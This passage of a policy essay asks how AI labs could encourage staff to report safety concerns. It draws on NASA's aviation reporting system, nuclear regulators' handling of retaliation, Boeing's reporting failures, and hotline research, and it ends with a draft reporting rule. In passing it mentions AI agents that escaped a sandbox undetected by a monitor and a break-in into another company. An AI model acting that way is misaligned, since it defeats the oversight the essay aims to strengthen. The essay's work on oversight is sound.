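4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of the report, without keeping a copy.
6. Analysts remove anything else that could identify someone, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

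The FAA says that NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA will not use the report itself against them. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence don't qualify. The protection therefore works best for near misses, and the engineer's log roughly fits that description.

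An AI lab that copied the FAA's word "inadvertent" would leave staff unprotected when they broke a rule they had misunderstood. Rotor & Wing International describes a 1982 case, *Ferguson v. NTSB*, as the longtime standard guide to the word's meaning. In the court's illustration, someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if they never meant to spill it, because they chose to put it there. An engineer who sends a log to an outside evaluator because she thinks the rules allow it has also made a choice, so her act would not count as inadvertent.

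The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. The total has passed 2.3 million. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but the recipients often do. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather.

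These figures show that many people are willing to report, but not what share of problems they report. NASA warns that the several thousand reports it gets each year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude could be more than half of all such events or a small fraction. The number of reports also depends on how much flying there is. It fell 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the industry.

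It is also hard to tell which feature persuades people to report. In the law review article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun asked whether immunity was the vital provision. The volume of reports doesn't show whether it was, because ASRS has offered anonymity, immunity and an independent recipient together since it opened.

Anonymity would be harder to provide at an AI lab than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly into the same airports, so any of them could have written an unnamed report. The engineer may be the only person who opened her log, so even an unnamed report could identify her. A system shared by several labs would hide her better. It would also let one lab learn from another's near miss, whereas TWA's pilots could not learn from another airline's. The labs would first have to find a recipient they all trusted with their secrets.

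### What a nuclear regulator does about fear

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) forbids the companies it licenses from punishing workers who raise safety concerns with their employer or with the NRC. Its rule, section 50.7 of the federal nuclear regulations, also forbids any employment or settlement agreement that would discourage workers from raising them. Workers who suffer retaliation can complain to the Labor Department, and the NRC can separately penalise the company. The rule mainly protects reports of possible violations, but nuclear regulations cover so much of a plant's work that a serious safety concern will usually involve a possible violation. AI labs are subject to far fewer regulations, so a similar rule would protect fewer of the safety concerns their staff might raise.

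The NRC also acts when it has no violation to punish. If it decides that staff are afraid to raise concerns, it sends the plant a "chilling effect letter", in which it describes the problem and asks what the company will do about it. It sent one in March 2016 to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned utility that runs the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee.

The NRC had been reviewing the Watts Bar nuclear plant since 2015. In January 2016, someone used the hotline of TVA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to allege a "chilled/hostile working environment" among reactor operators. The inspector general investigated and passed information to the NRC (TVA Office of the Inspector General, *Request for Final Action*, 2017). The NRC then concluded that operators did not feel free to raise concerns through every available channel without fear of retaliation. In its press release,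 the NRC (2016) added that people outside the control room may have unduly influenced some licensed operators.

The letter also said that the NRC had found no serious safety violations, according to OHS Online's *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (2017). The regulator treated fear as a hazard in itself and acted before any accident occurred. No American agency has a comparable routine for AI labs.

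The NRC gave TVA 30 days to send a plan. TVA's managers replied with a list of meetings, surveys and messages to staff. According to Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment*, they also accepted that some workers may have felt intimidated, or felt that production came before safety, while TVA was preparing to start a second reactor. Staff at an AI lab could easily feel the same in the weeks before a launch.

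After a follow-up inspection that autumn, NRC (2016) wrote that operators had feared retaliation and had also felt that nobody was addressing their concerns.

TVA commissioned an investigation that it called independent, but the inspector general found that managers had influenced it. TVA's employee concerns office told the investigators what they could and could not include in their report, and wrote the executive summary itself, according to passages quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*. An AI lab that hires outsiders to investigate a complaint should expect staff to ask who wrote the report's summary.

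After mediation in June 2017, TVA agreed to a binding order requiring many corrective actions. Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant* describes a meeting on 18 October 2018 at which TVA officials briefed the NRC on their progress. Three days earlier, TVA had put on leave an employee who had raised numerous safety concerns and had complained to the NRC about a manager creating a chilled environment. TVA dismissed the employee in January 2019, and the NRC concluded that the concerns were part of the reason.

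When the NRC wrote to TVA in 2016, TVA had already been under an order about the same kind of problem, covering all three of its nuclear stations. So a regulator can find out that staff are afraid, but a decade of letters and orders did not reliably stop TVA from giving them reason to be. Things might have been worse without the NRC, and one troubled operator is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

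### A formal way to disagree

The NRC has a separate procedure for its own staff, called the differing professional opinion, for technical disagreements that need not involve wrongdoing. An employee who thinks the agency has made an unsafe decision submits a written objection. Managers then appoint a small panel, including at least one person the employee suggested. The panel examines the objection and makes a recommendation to a senior manager, who decides and gives reasons. The employee can appeal to a more senior official. The NRC can publish the outcome if the employee agrees.

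The NRC's procedure suits a puzzling log better than a misconduct investigation does. OpenAI's policy lets reviewers drop a safety concern once they are satisfied that the right people have decided. The NRC's procedure would close that gap because it requires someone to answer the objection itself. But such a review usually takes months and the engineer has two weeks, so a lab would need a much faster version for concerns about a release. There is also little evidence on whether the procedure leads staff to raise objections they would otherwise keep to themselves.

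### Why a busy hotline can be a good sign

Most large companies have a hotline, and their leaders may have reason to worry when nobody uses it. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, analyzes more than a million reports from hotlines run by NAVEX, the company whose software Anthropic chose for its own reporting channel. Companies that received more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less to settle them. In an earlier summary of the work, the researchers reported 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years for a company one standard deviation above average in its use of the system.

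The likely explanation is that managers can fix problems they know about before anyone sues. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, in which case the hotline had less effect than it appears. The researchers compared companies that already had hotlines and did not assign reporting habits at random. Most reports were also about ordinary workplace problems, such as harassment or theft, rather than dangers that experts dispute.

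NASA took a similar view of its own figures in 2023, when reports passed 100,000 a year and it called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes a smaller reporting programme, for charter and private aviation, whose monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. Its organisers listed safer flying, the end of winter weather and lower participation as possible causes.

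A lab could resolve some of this ambiguity by comparing staff reports with a measure that does not depend on staff. If employee reports double while automated monitors flag the same share of transcripts as last quarter, the models are probably misbehaving about as often as before and staff are reporting more of what they see. If both figures double, the lab should investigate the models first.

### Boeing had channels and staff still hesitated

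Boeing had an internal reporting system called Speak Up and a policy against retaliation. After two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert panel to review the company's safety culture. The panel read thousands of pages of Boeing's documents, interviewed more than 250 people and published its findings in February 2024.

The panel found that Boeing's senior managers and other employees had different impressions of the company's safety culture. Staff were confused about which of Boeing's several reporting systems to use and how they worked, and many preferred to tell their manager. The panel also found that some hesitated to report problems because they feared retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit whose engineers approve aircraft on the FAA's behalf, partly to protect them from interference, but managers could still affect the engineers' pay and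 chances of being laid off.

The panel relied on interviews and documents, so it could not say how many concerns went unreported. Its findings are still a warning for AI labs, which have been adding reporting channels. OpenAI and Anthropic both have separate channels for different kinds of concern, and the engineer can't easily tell which kind she has. Each new channel may have a good purpose, but choosing among them takes effort, which is part of *e* in the earlier formula.

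### Should AI labs work like nuclear plants?

David Robinson led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety reports, which describe each major model's risks. He resigned after three and a half years and argued in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that AI labs should adopt the habits of nuclear power stations and busy airports.

OpenAI's method is to release a model, look for problems and improve the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example of such a failure. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

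*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the departing staffer described his former colleagues as clever and hard-working but always hurrying to the next launch. A fuller account in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. In its summary, his two main recommendations are that labs borrow expertise from industries that have it and that, before building much stronger systems, they develop a science that can ensure models behave safely when nobody is watching.

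OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. A spokesperson said the company ensures its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches, but he was not an engineer and his experience is of one company. In the press accounts, he complains about haste, not punishment. That fits the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's account gives no sign that fear kept anyone quiet. Haste can also suppress concerns, because an engineer racing to finish her own work has little time to study a log closely.

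One weakness of the comparison with nuclear power is that nobody can yet specify a safe model precisely, whereas reactor designers know what a meltdown is and can calculate when fuel will melt. The journalist Josh Marshall finds Robinson's call for nuclear-style regulation reasonable, but in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) he doubts that "alignment" is a coherent idea. If he is right, a regulator could not check whether a model met a rule requiring alignment. It could still require backups, a person with authority to stop a test, and a working route for raising concerns, because none of these depends on a definition of alignment.

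AI also spreads more easily than reactors do. OpenAI has argued, though not in reply to Robinson, that dangerous abilities will not stay within a few leading labs, because models developed elsewhere, including open ones, will increasingly catch up. Inspectors can visit every reactor in the country but not every computer with a downloaded model. This is a serious objection to relying on licences alone, but a weaker one to rules about staff concerns, since the strongest models still come from a small number of companies whose staff a regulator could protect.

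Some misbehaviour appears only when people use a model, so planning would not find it, as defenders of OpenAI's method could point out. Aviation also learns from use, but it has a system for getting reports of near misses to people who can prevent the next one. Labs could immediately adopt the nuclear industry's rules on retaliation, although TVA's history shows that these rules would not be enough by themselves.

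### What labs are right to keep secret

Some information at an AI lab could do harm if it leaked. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the lab's monitors or safeguards, and the lab could never get it back. A log can contain passwords, or the exact steps an agent took to break into another company's system, and a criminal could repeat those steps before the company fixed the flaw. Labs also depend on trade secrets to stay ahead of rivals, and some of those rivals may be less careful.

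Leaks can also set back safety work. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed said leaks had set back their talks with other labs. Leaders who no longer trust staff after a leak will probably let fewer of them see logs and test results, so the next strange log may go to someone who doesn't recognise what it shows.

These are good reasons to restrict what staff share, but they don't justify restricting every fact about a model's behaviour, because staff seldom have to reveal a secret to give a warning. The engineer's warning, that an agent got out of its sandbox and the monitor missed it, would be of little use to a thief. Nolan reports that in the same week that it dismissed the three researchers, OpenAI told more than 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, so it can evidently share such facts when it chooses to.

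Whoever investigates the warning will need to see the log itself. American intelligence agencies have the same problem with classified information, so they name recipients who are cleared to see it. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, after taking legal advice, held back a credible complaint past that deadline. A reporting route for secret concerns can therefore fail if the concerns must pass through a leader who can block them.

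### A draft rule for the engineer's lab

The following rule combines parts of these systems. It would add to whatever rights staff already have under the law.

1. You may take a worry about a model, with the full log, to any of three named people: the head of incident response, a member of the board's safety committee, or an investigator at an approved outside evaluator. All three have clearance to see the log. You don't need your manager's permission.
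2. You may tell an approved outside evaluator that a model did something unexpected, what it did in general terms, when and how often it happened, and how the lab responded. You may not share weights, passwords, customer data or working instructions for an attack, except with the named people who have clearance. If you are unsure, ask the lab's disclosure officer, who will answer within one working day.
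3. The lab will not punish you for sharing something that you reasonably believed this rule allowed, provided that you report the mistake within ten days of noticing it. This does not protect anyone who knowingly shares forbidden material.
4. Whoever receives your report will tell you within two working days who is examining it, and will tell you the result before the model's release. If they miss either deadline, your report goes to the whole safety committee.
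5. Every three months the lab will publish how many reports staff made, how many led to a change, how long the replies took and how many mistakes it excused under paragraph 3.

No AI lab is known to have tested this combination. The evidence for each part comes from elsewhere, and some of it is thin:

| Part | Closest evidence | Main cost | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipients | NASA receives reports that the FAA would otherwise handle; Boeing's staff were confused by several channels | More people can see the log, so more people could leak it | Whether staff would trust an evaluator that the lab has approved |
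| Written list | Workers criticised employers more after three states narrowed non-disclosure agreements | Someone could piece together a secret from several permitted facts | Whether a list leads staff to tell evaluators more |
| Protection for mistakes | ASRS has combined immunity with a high volume of reports for decades | Some careless people will escape punishment | Whether immunity works when the lab knows who reported |
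| Deadline for a reply | Watts Bar operators felt that nobody addressed their concerns | Experts spend time on false alarms | Whether a deadline by itself brings out more concerns |
| Published counts | Companies with busier hotlines later faced fewer lawsuits | A high number may produce bad headlines | Whether more reports at an AI lab mean fewer incidents |

The protection for mistakes uses the words "reasonably believed" so that it covers an engineer who chose to send a log but misjudged the rule. The FAA's test would not cover that engineer. The lab would have to decide what was reasonable, and staff may not trust it to be fair when the mistake has embarrassed someone senior. The lab could instead leave the decision to the board's safety committee or to an outside lawyer whom management cannot dismiss.

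The staff time needed to meet the deadline is easier to estimate. If staff made 40 reports a month and an expert took two hours to assess each one, the reviews would take 80 hours, or about half of one person's working month. That is little time for a company with thousands of employees, though some reports would take much longer and the number of reports would probably rise just before a launch. A rushed reviewer might also start closing reports just to meet the deadline. Publishing how many reports led to a change would make such closures easier to notice.

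A lab should not set a target for the number of reports, because a manager whose bonus depended on a low number would discourage reporting, and one who needed a high number might collect trivial reports. NASA publishes its monthly count of reports by occupation, which in February 2026 included 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. A lab with only six red-teamers couldn't safely publish a separate count for them, because even a single report might reveal who made it.

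The outside evaluator needs some independence too. If the lab can edit the evaluator's findings, staff may doubt that the evaluator is independent, as TVA's workers could have doubted their "independent" investigation. The lab could remove only material on the forbidden list and let the evaluator say publicly whether the lab had changed anything else.

The parts may work only in combination. In the example with valuable shares and a work visa, the engineer expected to lose 22 and gain 10 by speaking. If the written list and the protection for mistakes halved her estimate of the chance of a penalty, her expected loss would fall to 12, which is still more than 10, so she would stay silent. If the deadline and the published counts instead raised her estimate of the chance that a report changes something from 0.1 to 0.15, her expected gain would rise to 15, which is still less than 22, so she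 would also stay silent. With both changes, the gain of 15 would exceed the loss of 12, and she would report the log.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a lab should test the whole rule before testing its parts. If it introduced the parts one at a time, each might seem to do nothing, and the lab might drop them all. It could instead start by giving half its teams the whole rule. If those teams withheld fewer concerns than the others, the lab could then find out which parts were unnecessary.
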